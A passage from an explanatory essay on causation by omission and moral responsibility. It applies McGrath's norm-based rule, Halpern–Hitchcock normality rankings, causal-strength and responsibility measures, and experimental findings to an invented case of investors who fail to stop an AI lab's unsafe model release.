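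A more promising answer is a duty not to fund a lab without safeguards. Before investing, an investor would have to check that someone suitable can stop an unsafe release. That could be someone other than the investor, such as Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The OECD's guidance supports something similar. It advises companies to use contracts to build leverage into new business relationships, and notes that early-stage investors can often influence a project as it takes shape. It also reports that annual venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, so these investors, acting together, could affect a large part of the industry.

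Under this duty, we ask whether Cedar should have insisted on a safeguard when it invested and whether the safeguard would have worked, rather than whether Cedar could have stopped the release this month. If the lab would have accepted an independent safety veto in return for Cedar's money, and whoever held the veto would have used it, then Cedar's failure to insist was a cause of the outage. If five other funds were ready to invest without conditions, Cedar's insistence would probably have achieved nothing, so its failure to insist would not count as a cause under the but-for test.

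Cedar also acted, by giving the lab money. If the lab could not have built the model without that money, the payment was a cause of the outage in the ordinary sense, regardless of Cedar's duties. The electricity company's deliveries were causes in the same sense, so we can infer little about responsibility from this. The OECD's example of the monitoring system suggests that warning signs also matter. When the same seller supplies the system to a university for a study, and the university secretly monitors its own staff, the seller doesn't count as contributing, because nothing about the stated use or the customer gave it reason to expect this. By analogy, Cedar's payment would be more serious if the lab had already released models that failed their tests than if its record was good.

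Giving up control is an act, unlike never having had it. McGrath describes a doctor on his way to restart a patient's heart, who will stop only if her husband signs a form refusing resuscitation. The husband signs, and she dies. His signing was a cause of her death because it stopped treatment that would have saved her. If Cedar had held a veto and exchanged it for cheaper non-voting shares a week before the release, it would likewise have removed an obstacle to the release. We could count the exchange as a cause without finding that Cedar had a duty to act, though Cedar might still be able to justify it.

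A narrow view of roles also has the awkward result that, if a lab never gave anyone the job of stopping unsafe releases, it may seem that nobody's omission caused the outage. McGrath's case of Alice's vacation provides an answer. McGrath doesn't count Andrew's failure to water the plant as a cause of its death, but she does count Alice's failure to arrange for its care, because owners are supposed to have their houseplants watered even if somebody else does the watering. Similarly, the people who set up and run a lab are supposed to make someone responsible for safety. If they didn't, their failure may be a cause, and the same can be true of investors who helped write the charter, given the duty not to fund without safeguards. Where even that duty can't be established, we should accept that the lab's decision to release the model was a cause but no investor's omission was.

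### Whether the argument is circular

People often use causation to justify holding someone responsible. They say that Ash is responsible for the outage because Ash caused it. But on McGrath's rule, Ash caused the outage only because Ash had a duty to prevent it, so Ash's responsibility seems to depend entirely on that duty. Someone who doubts that Ash is responsible probably also doubts that Ash had the duty, so telling them that Ash was a cause won't persuade them.

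The usual reply is that the duty and the responsibility are distinct and arise at different times. Ash had a duty to block the model from the moment it failed its test, before the outage, and would have had that duty even if the hospital had never bought the model. Responsibility for the outage could arise only once it happened, and it requires more than a breach of duty. If the lab would have ignored a veto, or if a storm had already shut down the hospital, Ash would still have breached the duty but would not have been responsible for the outage.

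Calling Ash a cause means that the harm occurred and that the omitted act would have prevented it, and neither follows from Ash's duty. Dale may have breached a promise to vote against the directors, but the outage didn't depend on its vote. Two people who agree about everyone's duties could still disagree about who was responsible for the outage, and they could settle this by finding out how the lab would have responded if the investors had acted.

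This can also explain the link McGrath sees between Barry's responsibility for the plant's death and the claim that his omission was a cause of it. Both depend on the same two facts, that he had promised to water the plant and that it would have lived if he had watered it, so we don't have to derive either from the other.

The reply works only if we can establish the duty without referring to the outcome. It would be circular to argue that Ash must have had a duty because the outage was so terrible. It would also be circular to decide that Ash "contributed" under the OECD's standards because it stayed silent, and then to infer a duty from that classification. A duty to use leverage avoids this problem because it depends on Ash's link to the lab and on what Ash could have known before the release.

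The objection is still partly right. On this view, causation depends on duty, so one cannot prove Ash's duty by first proving that Ash was a cause.

### Questions to ask about a claimed duty

In a real case, somebody will claim that an investor had a duty to prevent the harm. A judge of the claim should ask:

- **What did the duty require?** It should identify an act, such as blocking a model or withholding a payment, and not just a general concern for safety.
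- **Was it the investor's own duty?** It may instead have belonged to a director whom the investor appointed, to the company's managers or to everyone able to help.
- **Was it in force when the lab made the decision?** Look for a dated contract, pledge or standard, and check whether the investor had accepted it, withdrawn it or obtained a valid release from it.
- **Why did the investor have the power?** The negotiations, and the information the lab had to send with each request for consent, may show whether a veto was for safety or for protecting money.
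- **If other investors ignored similar duties, why?** They may all have been in breach, or their conduct may show that the agreements never required them to act.
- **Could the investor have insisted on a safeguard earlier?** This matters most for an investor that gave up control or never asked for any.
- **Would the required act have prevented the harm?** If not, the investor may have breached its duty, but that breach did not cause the harm.
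- **Could we have stated the duty the day before the harm?** If we can't describe it without mentioning what happened afterward, we have probably inferred it from our wish to blame the investor.

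## Compare several investors who all stayed silent

When several parties stay silent, each can point to the others. Ash can say that Eden might have paid, and Birch's appointee can say that six other directors would have outvoted any objection. Listing the combinations of acts that would have stopped the outage makes the parties easier to compare.

### The release as a structural model

A structural model is a set of variables and equations from which we can work out what would happen under each combination of choices. For the release, we can start with four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

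- R: the lab decides to release the model.
- A: Ash uses its veto.
- E: Eden pays the lab to wait.
- H: the hospital's systems fail.

One equation connects them:

H = R × (1 − A) × (1 − E)

The harm occurs only if the lab decides to release the model and nobody blocks it. In the actual case, R was 1 and both A and E were 0, so H was 1. To run the but-for test, we change one variable directly, keep the other choices fixed and recalculate H. Changing either A or E to 1 makes H 0. The equation determines H from R, A and E, and we can't use it in reverse. If a power cut had kept the model offline, the hospital's systems would have survived, but we couldn't infer that Ash had used its veto.

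A and E play the same part in this equation, so a rule that uses only the equation has to treat Ash and Eden alike. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, meaning sameness of structure, and they show that it also affects cases where people act. In one case, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In another, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee while a bodyguard adds an antidote to it, and either alone would have kept him alive. The two cases have the same equations. Yet the match seems to be a cause of the fire, while most people would deny that the antidote caused the man's survival, since there was no poison in the cup.

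### Ranking the alternatives

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a full list of values, one for each variable. To show that Ash's silence caused the outage, we need a witness, which is a world where Ash acts and the outage doesn't happen. The silence counts as a cause only if the witness is at least as normal as the actual world. Some worlds can't be compared, for example because each is more normal than the other in a different respect. A witness that can't be compared with the actual world doesn't qualify.

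The outage has three simple witnesses, or scenarios in which it doesn't happen: the lab holds back, Ash vetoes the release, or Eden pays for a delay. Halpern and Hitchcock use the case of the neighbor who didn't water the flowers to show that rival views of omissions correspond to different rankings of such scenarios. The same approach works for the release.

| View | Ranking, most normal first | Causes of the outage |
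|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Lab holds back; what actually happened; Ash vetoes or Eden pays | The lab's decision |
| Omissions have a secondary status (Dowe) | Lab holds back; Ash vetoes or Eden pays; what actually happened | The lab's decision and, to a lesser degree, both omissions |
| Every omission that passes the but-for test is a cause (Lewis) | Lab holds back, Ash vetoes or Eden pays, all equally normal; what actually happened | All three equally |
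| It depends on what is normal (McGrath) | Lab holds back or Ash vetoes; what actually happened; Eden pays | The lab's decision and Ash's silence |

The first ranking always treats doing nothing as more normal than doing something, but it can be hard to tell the two apart. For example, an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath might be doing something, or might simply be not breathing.

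In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) calculate that five yes-or-no variables allow 32 worlds, which can be ranked in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders. To judge a party that passes the but-for test, we only have to compare the actual world with that party's witness, so we don't need a complete ranking.

The ranking can also handle many bystanders. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) imagines a hospital with 100 doctors. The one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, and he stays sick, though any of the other 99 could have treated him. Halpern includes all 100 doctors in the model. He ranks the world where the assigned doctor treats the patient above the actual world, and the worlds where another doctor treats him below it, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. We could instead leave the other 99 out of the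 model, as we usually leave out oxygen when explaining a fire, but that would exclude them by our choice of variables. With the ranking, we could likewise include a thousand rich strangers in the model of the release without making any of them a cause.

A witness only has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so one that is equally normal qualifies. Suppose Ash had a veto and was free to use it or not. If we rank the two choices as equally normal, Ash's silence was a cause of the outage. This is the broad reading of McGrath's rule. Anyone who prefers the stricter reading has to rank silence as more normal than the veto, or treat the two as incomparable, unless some standard called for the veto.

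Halpern shares the worry that normality can be set freely, since Ash's lawyers could clear it by ranking the veto as less normal than what actually happened. He replies that some rankings are easier to defend than others, and that the law often supplies the standard. If a seat belt breaks and a passenger dies, we could call the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal requirement, but if it met the requirement and broke under extreme force, we would blame the circumstances of the crash. The terms of Ash's contract could settle the veto's ranking in the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock add that a norm such as "don't cause problems" would make the ranking circular.

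The theory doesn't always match what people say about causes, either. *Following the FAD* presents evidence of mismatches in several variations on a simple case, and proposes a fix based on a link between responsibility and the way people ordinarily talk about causes. The ranking is therefore more useful for stating a verdict about Ash precisely than for proving it.

### How much more of a cause is Ash than Eden?

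Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to compare causes. They expect us to call a party's conduct a cause more readily the more normal that party's best witness is. If a veto would have been more normal than a stranger's payment, they would expect us to call Ash's inaction a cause more readily than Eden's, but a ranking can't show how much more readily.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a measure that gives a number. Like Hitchcock and Knobe, they assume that people judge causes by imagining mostly normal alternatives. For Ash, the procedure is:

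1. Imagine Ash either staying silent or acting. The more normal its silence, the more often you imagine it silent.
2. If you imagined Ash acting, keep Eden silent, as it actually was, and check whether the outage goes away. This tests whether Ash's silence was necessary.
3. If you imagined Ash silent, let Eden's choice vary according to how normal each option is, and check whether the outage still happens. This tests whether Ash's silence was sufficient.
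4. Repeat this many times. The strength of Ash's silence as a cause is the proportion of trials in which the answer was yes.

The answer in step 2 is always yes, because a veto would have stopped the release. The answer in step 3 is yes whenever you imagine Eden silent too. A party's strength is therefore the chance that it acts, plus the chance that it stays silent multiplied by the chance that the other party stays silent.

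These "chances" reflect both statistical and prescriptive norms, and Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two. Suppose we set the chance of Ash's silence at 0.2, because it had agreed to block models that failed their tests, and the chance of Eden's silence at 0.99, because nobody expected it to pay. If investors hardly ever use their vetoes, we could instead let that habit raise Ash's figure to 0.95. All these inputs are invented to show how the measure behaves.

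| | Ash's silence at 0.2 | Ash's silence at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength for Ash | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9905 |
| Strength for Eden | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9505 |
| Difference | 0.79 | 0.04 |

With the first set of numbers, Ash is by far the stronger cause, but Eden's strength isn't zero. Making Eden's payment even less normal barely lowers that strength. It is still 0.2 if we set Eden's silence to 1, because the outage follows from Eden's silence whenever Ash is silent too. The measure makes bystanders weaker causes, but still counts them as causes. To say that Eden was not a cause at all, we would have to add a cutoff, and the measure gives us no basis for choosing its value.

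Adding strangers lowers each stranger's score. Suppose there are a hundred, all with silence at 0.99, and we test whether one party's silence was sufficient by letting everyone else's choices vary. Each stranger then scores about 0.08, and Ash about 0.87. The strangers' scores add up to more than 8, so a score can't be someone's share of the causation.

Ash and Eden differ little in causal strength under the second set of numbers. Ash's strength falls only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9905, while Eden's rises from 0.208 to 0.9505. In general, the gap between their strengths equals the difference in how normal their silences are, so it shrinks as Ash's silence becomes more normal. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested a related prediction, that the effect of one factor breaking a norm depends on whether the other factor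 breaks one too. They found robust evidence for it in a study with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms about how things should function.

Whether we should use 0.95 depends on our purpose. If we want to predict what people will say, we may well need to include investors' habits, though these may matter less than the agreement. Icard and colleagues cite a version of the pen experiment in which professors always took pens against the rules and assistants never took any, though they were allowed to. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. If we want to judge Ash, we should stay with 0.2, because other investors' neglect doesn't excuse breaking an agreement.

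Halpern and Hitchcock describe a related case in which a neighbor known to be unreliable is asked to water someone's flowers. They suspect that she is no less to blame when the flowers die, but that people may call her less of a cause because they assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose her. A lab that gave its only safety veto to an investor known to approve everything would be in the homeowner's position. The two-party measure leaves out the lab's share of the responsibility, because the lab's choice of veto holder isn't one of its variables, and makes Eden look worse instead.

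### Two investors with vetoes

Suppose another investor, Fern, also had a veto and had also agreed to block failed models. The comparison between Ash and Fern depends on whether one veto was enough.

If either veto would have stopped the release, both silences pass the but-for test, because the hospital's systems would have kept running if either Ash or Fern had acted, whatever the other did. With both silences at 0.2, the measure gives each of them 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. This is lower than the 0.998 that Ash scores beside Eden, although Ash did the same thing in both cases, because Ash's silence is less reliably sufficient for the outage when a second investor is supposed to step in. That may explain why people would be less inclined to name Ash as a cause, but it doesn't make Ash's breach any less serious.

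If the contracts instead require both investors to object before the lab has to stop, neither silence passes the but-for test, because the lab would have gone ahead if only one had objected. Each silence was sufficient for the outage but not necessary, so its strength as a cause equals the figure for how normal it was. If we put Ash's silence at 0.2 because it had made a clear promise, and Fern's at 0.95 because it had promised nothing, the measure gives the odd result that Fern is a much stronger cause than Ash.

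Icard and colleagues call this effect "abnormal deflation". In two experiments, they found it in people's judgments about cases where either of two factors alone was enough for a result. Those cases involved events, such as two people walking into a room with a motion detector, rather than omissions. Even if people judge silent investors the same way, the measure would be a bad guide to responsibility here, because the investor that broke a clear promise would score lower than the one that broke none.

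Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004) offers a better account of investors who have to act together. In her example, a dangerous chemical leaks at a plant. Two employees in separate rooms each have a button, and they can prevent an explosion only by pressing both at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but each knows what to do. Both decide to keep reading their magazines, and the explosion follows.

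Sartorio compares this with a case in which the employee at the first button again keeps reading, but a machine controls the second button and gets stuck. She argues that the employee's failure to press his button didn't cause the explosion, since pressing it would have achieved nothing. If we counted his failure as a cause because pressing the button would have worked had the other one not been stuck, we would also have to count a man's failure to swim out to a drowning child as a cause of her drowning, even when sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. By imagining such obstacles away, we could make almost any omission a cause of almost anything that followed.

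But what the first employee caused shouldn't depend on whether a person or a machine left the second button unpressed. So if his failure wasn't a cause when the machine got stuck, it wasn't a cause in the original case either. The same goes for his colleague.

Still, both employees seem responsible for the explosion in the original case. If neither were, each one's misconduct would excuse the other's, even though nothing would have exploded if both had done their jobs. Sartorio concludes that someone can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each of them is responsible for that failure. She compares this to someone who doesn't clap after a concert, which makes another person think he is rude. His failure to bring his hands together causes that belief, not the stillness of either hand by itself.

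On this view, Ash and Fern's joint failure to object caused the outage, but neither investor's own silence did. If both had agreed to object, both are responsible for the outage, even though neither veto would have changed anything on its own.

Halpern and Hitchcock reach a different answer by building on a definition by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This definition lets us suppose that Fern acted differently before we run the but-for test on Ash. If Fern had objected, the outcome would have depended on Ash, so Ash's silence was a cause, and by the same argument so was Fern's. This result fits the common idea that responsibility requires causation. But the definition also seems to count Ash's silence as a cause if Fern tried to object and a fault in the lab's email system lost the message. It seems to count the inaction of the man on the beach as a cause too, since working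 email and a beach without sharks are both normal. Sartorio's account avoids these results but gives up the idea that responsibility requires causation.

In practice, the two approaches disagree mainly about such accidents. So when an investor says its veto alone would have been useless, we need to find out why the other investor didn't veto. If the other investor neglected a duty too, the excuse fails. If something outside both investors' control blocked the other veto, Sartorio would hold the first investor responsible for not trying, but not for the outage.

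### Directors who could have been outvoted

The vote of Birch's appointee fails the but-for test, and so does every other director's, because the remaining six would still have approved the release. For such cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how far each vote was from being decisive. It defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. These changes must leave the outcome the same if the party acts as it actually did. If no such changes would make the outcome depend on the party, the degree is 0.

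The lab needs four of the seven votes to release a model. If the vote is 7 to 0, three other directors would have to switch sides to make it 4 to 3, at which point the appointee's vote would be decisive. So k is 3, and the appointee's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

| Vote for and against release | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree for each director who voted for release |
|---|---|---|
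| 7 to 0 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 6 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 to 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 1 |

Directors who voted against the release have a degree of responsibility of 0. If Birch's appointee would have followed Birch's advice, Birch's failure to give it also has a degree of 1/4 when the vote is 7 to 0, because the advice would have changed the appointee's vote. Whether Birch had a duty to advise the appointee is a separate question.

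Halpern later added normality to the definition, requiring the imagined world to be at least as normal as the actual one. When the vote is 7 to 0, the imagined world is one where four directors vote against the release. As with Ash, the result depends on duty. If the directors were supposed to reject any model that failed its safety test, the imagined world is more normal than the actual one, and the appointee's degree of responsibility stays at 1/4. If they had considered the test properly and were free to decide either way, we might rank their actual vote as more normal, and the degree would be 0.

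Halpern calls the formula "naive" and discusses several alternatives. Responsibility might fall faster as k rises, for example as 1/2ᵏ, which would give the appointee 1/8 at 7 to 0. Unequal holdings are harder to handle. Suppose one shareholder has 1,000 votes and another has one, and both support the winning side. If the large holder can split its votes, the small holder gets a degree of 1/2, because its vote would be decisive if the large holder's were split evenly. Dale's share of the lab's votes is about as small as that holder's, and few people would say that it was half as responsible as a holder who could decide the result alone. Halpern suggests giving votes different weights, or counting how many of the possible changes would make a vote decisive, but he doesn't settle on one method.

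In the invented case, Dale doesn't need this correction. Shareholders didn't vote on the release, so no change in their votes that day could have made Dale's vote decisive. Dale's degree for not voting is therefore 0.

Cedar could have withheld its payment. Suppose the lab needed the money, but another lender was ready to replace it. Cedar's payment then fails the but-for test, like the first assassin's shot in the example of the two assassins who aimed at a dictator. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, that shot is still a cause, because we can hold fixed that the second assassin never fired. If we likewise hold fixed that the other lender never lent anything, Cedar's payment becomes decisive and its degree of responsibility is 1. If we think it unreasonable to imagine a willing lender failing to lend, we have to change the lender's readiness first, and the degree falls to 1/2. Either way,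 "someone else would have paid" doesn't show that Cedar's money had no part in the release. The normality condition still applies, so we would need a reason to think that Cedar should have withheld the money.

### Blame and damages

Chockler and Halpern's term "degree of responsibility" is misleading, and they say "degree of criticality" might have been better. A director who decides alone and one in a 4 to 3 majority both get a degree of 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. We also can't compare these degrees with the strengths from Icard and colleagues' measure. Birch's appointee gets 1/4 and Eden gets 0.208, but the first number depends on how many votes had to change and the second on how normal two parties' silences were.

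The degrees also don't measure blame, because they take no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a party's "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility it should expect to have, given its information. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. They know that only one rifle holds a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each rifle was equally likely to hold the bullet, every marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

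Suppose a 7 to 0 vote and a 4 to 3 vote seemed equally likely to Birch's appointee beforehand. If the release was sure to cause an outage, the appointee's degree of blame is the average of 1/4 and 1, which is 5/8. If the test report suggested only a one-in-ten chance of an outage, the degree of blame is 1/16. An appointee who never opened the report might have seen no risk, which would make it 0. But we can instead use what the appointee should have known, and a director should have read the report. The degree of blame still isn't a full measure of moral blame, since it leaves out the appointee's intentions and other options.

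The degrees also don't determine how a court should divide damages. They need not add up to 1. The seven directors' degrees total 1.75 when the vote is 7 to 0, and the majority's total 4 when it is 4 to 3. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same instant, when either rock would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but if Billy has no money, a standard American rule lets the bottle's owner recover the whole $100 from Suzy, rather than only $50.

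## Check the verdict against how people judge

Under McGrath's rule, Ash's silence is a cause of the outage if Ash had agreed to block models that failed their tests, but Eden's silence is not. McGrath defends the rule largely by arguing that it fits what people would say about cases like Barry and Carlos, but she relies on her own sense of what they would say. Other researchers have asked ordinary people about such cases.

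In an early study, *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think*, Machery and Livengood (2007) told participants about Susan, a good climber who climbs a rope to the rafters of a gym. Most disagreed that the rope's not breaking caused her to reach the rafters. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues report in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions* that the average rating was 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 3.06 when the rope was old and worn. This seemed to count against the view that absences can be causes, but it fits McGrath's rule, which doesn't count the rope's not breaking as a cause because a rope isn't supposed to break. To test the rule, researchers needed pairs of omissions that differ only in whether some norm called for the omitted act.

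### The backup who didn't oil the machine

Henne and colleagues tested such pairs. Their first experiment uses an invented sport, Bash Ball, in which Runners try to enter the other team's zone while Bashers try to hit them with balls. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit and has to leave the game. Half of the 58 participants read that Bashers may talk to their Runners, and 72% of them agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to get out. The other half read that the rules forbid it, and 24% agreed.

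Zach's silence passes the but-for test in both versions, so the test can't explain the difference. The results also suggest that most people deny that an omission is a cause when it breaks no norm, as McGrath's rule implies they should, rather than just giving it a lower rating.

The ball game is also relevant to an investor with a bare veto, because the rules allowed Zach to speak but didn't require him to. Henne and colleagues treat his silence as abnormal because players are supposed to help their team win. A bare veto gives Ash permission to act, but Ash might not share a goal with the people the veto would protect. The experiment also compares permission with a ban, so we can't tell from it whether people would distinguish permission from a duty.

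In the second experiment, a machine breaks down because nobody oiled it, which was Janet's job. Some of the 65 participants read that Kate was the backup, and the others read that nobody expected her to oil it. Kate's omission was a cause of the breakdown according to 92% of those who read that she was the backup and 21% of the others. About 95% called Janet's omission a cause in both versions.

Kate the backup is the nearest tested parallel to a veto holder. A lab's managers are supposed to hold back a model that fails its safety test, just as Janet is supposed to oil the machine. Like Kate, an investor that has agreed to block failed models needs to act only if the managers don't. Participants didn't accept Janet's failure as an excuse for Kate, which suggests that the managers' failure wouldn't excuse the investor. An investor with no such agreement is more like Kate in the other version,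 who could have oiled the machine but had no reason to think it was up to her. The parallel is imperfect because Kate only had to oil a machine, whereas Ash would have had to overrule the lab's whole board.

A third experiment concerns two people who both break a rule. Scott and Frederick each take a dollar from a jar that holds two, and Kathy then can't buy milk. If she needs $1, she could have bought the milk had either of them left the jar alone. If she needs $2, she would have needed both of them to leave it alone, so neither act passes the but-for test. Participants still agreed that each of them caused the problem, and agreed more strongly than when she needed $1 (about 6.1 out of 7, against 5.1).

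The $2 version resembles the case in which Ash and Fern both had to object. It suggests that people would call each investor's silence a cause, contrary to Sartorio's view. It also conflicts with Icard and colleagues' measure, under which two promise-breaking investors are weaker causes when both had to object than when either objection was enough. But Scott and Frederick acted, and people may judge two silent investors differently.

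Survey participants sometimes answer the question they think the researchers have in mind. To reduce this problem, Henne and colleagues also ran a memory test. People tend to misremember a word as one that fits the story better. For example, readers who know that Max owed Sam money are more likely to recall that Max "paid" Sam when the text said "gave". In the experiment, 136 participants read that Kate's omission "allowed" the machine to break down, and later filled in the verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly recalled "caused", compared with 48% when she wasn't. The difference supports the survey results, though 48% is surprisingly high if most people don't regard her omission as a cause when she isn't the backup.

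The influence of Kate's role doesn't seem to come from hasty thinking. The researchers gave 113 philosophy students three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and her role influenced those who did well as much as those who did badly.

They then used the puzzles to test Beebee's claim that people call omissions causes because they confuse causing with explaining. They reasoned that if she is right, more reflective people should make this mistake less often. They found no such pattern among 148 economics students. The students were also as willing to say that Kate's omission "caused" the breakdown as to say that the machine broke down "because" of it.

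This is weak evidence against Beebee. The researchers concede that a failure to find a difference needs further study and that the puzzles may partly measure skill with numbers. Also, anyone who confused causing with explaining would answer both questions the same way, as these students did.

### Two drivers at an intersection

Lewis thinks that people leave many true claims about causes unsaid, so people asked what "caused" a harm may name only the most important cause. Clarke and colleagues therefore asked whether something was "one of the causes". In their story, Rachel isn't paying attention and drives through a red light, Greta drives through a green one, and their cars collide. On average, the 587 participants rated Rachel's conduct 5.96 out of 7 as one of the causes and Greta's 3.30, which is below the neutral point of 4.

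Some participants had first read that the collision had many causes and wouldn't have happened if Greta had acted differently. They were no more willing than the others to count her conduct as a cause. This supports McGrath's point that people actively deny that someone like Carlos is a cause. But Clarke and colleagues allow that some participants may have rejected a true statement because it sounded like an accusation.

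About 38% agreed at least slightly that Greta's conduct was a cause, so a large minority judged as Lewis would. In another version, a physics student says that Greta's driving into the intersection was one of the causes "considering the physics of the situation", and the question repeats that phrase. Her average rating rose to 4.62 in that version. We should therefore expect some people to call Eden's omission a cause, and perhaps more if the question focuses on how the outage happened rather than who was at fault.

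Greta's rating may also have been low because Rachel was so clearly at fault. In another version, the traffic light malfunctions and shows green to both drivers. Participants then rated Rachel's not stopping at 4.58, although she had broken no rule, and the malfunction at 6.13. Similarly, people might be more willing to call Eden's omission a cause if no investor had agreed to check the lab's releases.

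The ratings of the drivers also bear on whether silence can be a cause at all. Rachel's rating averaged 6.08 when the story described her as turning left and 5.98 when it described her as not stepping on the brakes. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) reports a small difference in a study of 806 people. They rated actions at 6.25 and inactions at 5.75, so they still clearly accepted inactions as causes. The difference reversed when another factor would have been enough to produce the result. So people don't refuse to count Ash's silence as a cause merely because Ash did nothing, regardless of what Beebee, Dowe and Moore think people ought to say.

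### What people imagine would have happened

These experiments show that norms matter to people but don't explain why. One possible explanation is that expectations affect what people imagine in place of the omission. In *Marbles in Inaction*, Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg showed participants a ball, B, rolling through a gate or missing it while another ball, A, lay still. They asked some of their 476 participants whether B went through, or missed, because A didn't hit it.

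Participants gave higher ratings when B went through the gate. The gate was small, so a hit had a good chance of making B miss if it was on target, but less chance of sending it through if it was off target. Ratings also rose when participants had already watched A redirect B, or when they learned that A belonged to a player who wanted to help or hinder B, because these expectations made an effective hit easier to imagine. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced A with a wall that could only block the gate or leave it open. Participants didn't have to guess what would have happened if the wall had moved, and their ratings were close to 90 out of 100 whether the ball went through or missed.

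Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021) developed this idea with three more experiments in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*. They argue that the surer people are that acting would have changed the result, the more they see the omission as a cause. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) applies the same approach to how people assign responsibility.

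On this account, Ash's veto resembles the wall, since it would have blocked the release. Cedar's payment is more like the marble, because withholding it could have led to a delay or a new lender, or had no effect. So unless people know that the lab had nowhere else to get the money, they should be less willing to call Cedar's omission a cause than Ash's, even if they think both had the same duty.

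Certainty about the result can't fully explain people's answers, though, because Kate's oil would have worked whether or not she was the backup. Her role must have affected the answers in some other way, perhaps by making people more likely to imagine her oiling the machine.

Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht (2010) proposed a rival theory that an absence causes an effect when removing a force leads to that effect, and they supported it with three experiments using animations. Stephan and colleagues object that a lack of rain can cause a drought even though no force is removed. The theory allows for forces that people only anticipated, and Ash's veto might count as one. But we would then have to explain why people anticipated Ash's veto and not Eden's payment, and the explanation would probably involve Ash's agreement.

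In the dissertation *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, Henne (2019) questions how far the earlier findings about norms extend. Participants saw a machine that played music while a blue wire was not touching a battery. A switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch it. Participants then chose whether the wire's not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music. Those who had seen only what actually happened chose "causes" more often when the wire was supposed to touch the battery. In a later experiment, 557 participants looked at several possible states of the machine and learned which combinations were impossible, and the norm then had no detectable effect. Henne suggests that norms mainly direct people's attention to certain alternatives and matter less once people consider the others.

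If that is right, someone who has worked through every combination of Ash's and Eden's choices may care less about what Ash had agreed to. But this wouldn't show that Ash's silence was the only cause, because Ash's and Eden's choices play the same role in those combinations. The norm for a switch on a machine is also much weaker than a promise. And choosing between "causes" and "allows" is different from deciding whether something is a cause at all.

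### What the investor knew

McGrath's rule doesn't depend on what a party knew, but people's judgments about causation do. *Causation by Ignorance* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2021) used stories in which someone at work causes harm, either knowingly or unknowingly. In one, a doctor gives a patient a drug that causes leg cramps in people with a certain blood type. Across the stories, 121 participants rated the claim that the agent caused the harm at an average of 6.22 out of 7 when the agent acted knowingly, and 3.96 when the agent acted unknowingly.

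The reason for the agent's ignorance also mattered. In a second experiment with 150 participants, someone had emailed the agent a warning. If the agent saw the email but didn't read it, the average causal rating was 5.73. If the system had marked it as spam and deleted it, the average was 3.52. Asked what could have gone differently, participants tended to suggest in the first case that the agent could have read the email, and in the second that someone else could have passed on the information.

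So many people would probably hesitate to call Ash's silence a cause if the lab forged its test report and Ash couldn't have found out. They would probably hesitate less if Ash received an honest report and never opened it. The agents in these stories acted, though, so the ratings for silent investors may differ. Under McGrath's rule, Ash's silence was a cause in both cases if its agreement required it to block the model.

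The finding also applies to judgments other than causal ones. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, repeated 12 earlier studies of how breaking a norm affects judgments of such things as causation, freedom and happiness. They added versions in which the person didn't know about the violation, and found that the effects depended largely on whether the person knew. Knowledge may also partly explain why it matters what usually happens. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* argues that unusual events influence causal judgments about people by changing what those people know. If so, a general habit of ignoring vetoes might matter most when Ash knew that nobody else was likely to step in.

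### Do people just mean that Ash is to blame?

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people's wish to blame someone distorts their causal judgments. On this view, participants call Rachel's conduct a cause because they want to blame her for running the red light. If they did the same with Ash, their answers would show only that they blamed it. Henne and colleagues (2021) report some evidence for views of this kind, including a study in which judgments of causation and blame were highly correlated.

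On a related view, "cause" has two meanings, one of which is roughly "is morally responsible for". People who deny that Greta caused the collision might then mean only that it wasn't her fault, and Lewis's side could read Alice's denial about Carlos the same way. This explanation wouldn't require anyone's judgment to be biased.

In the original version of Knobe and Fraser's 2008 pen experiment, assistants may take pens from the office and professors may not, but both usually do. One day a professor and an assistant each take pens, and none are left when someone needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2 out of 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8). Blame can easily explain this difference, because only the professor broke a rule.

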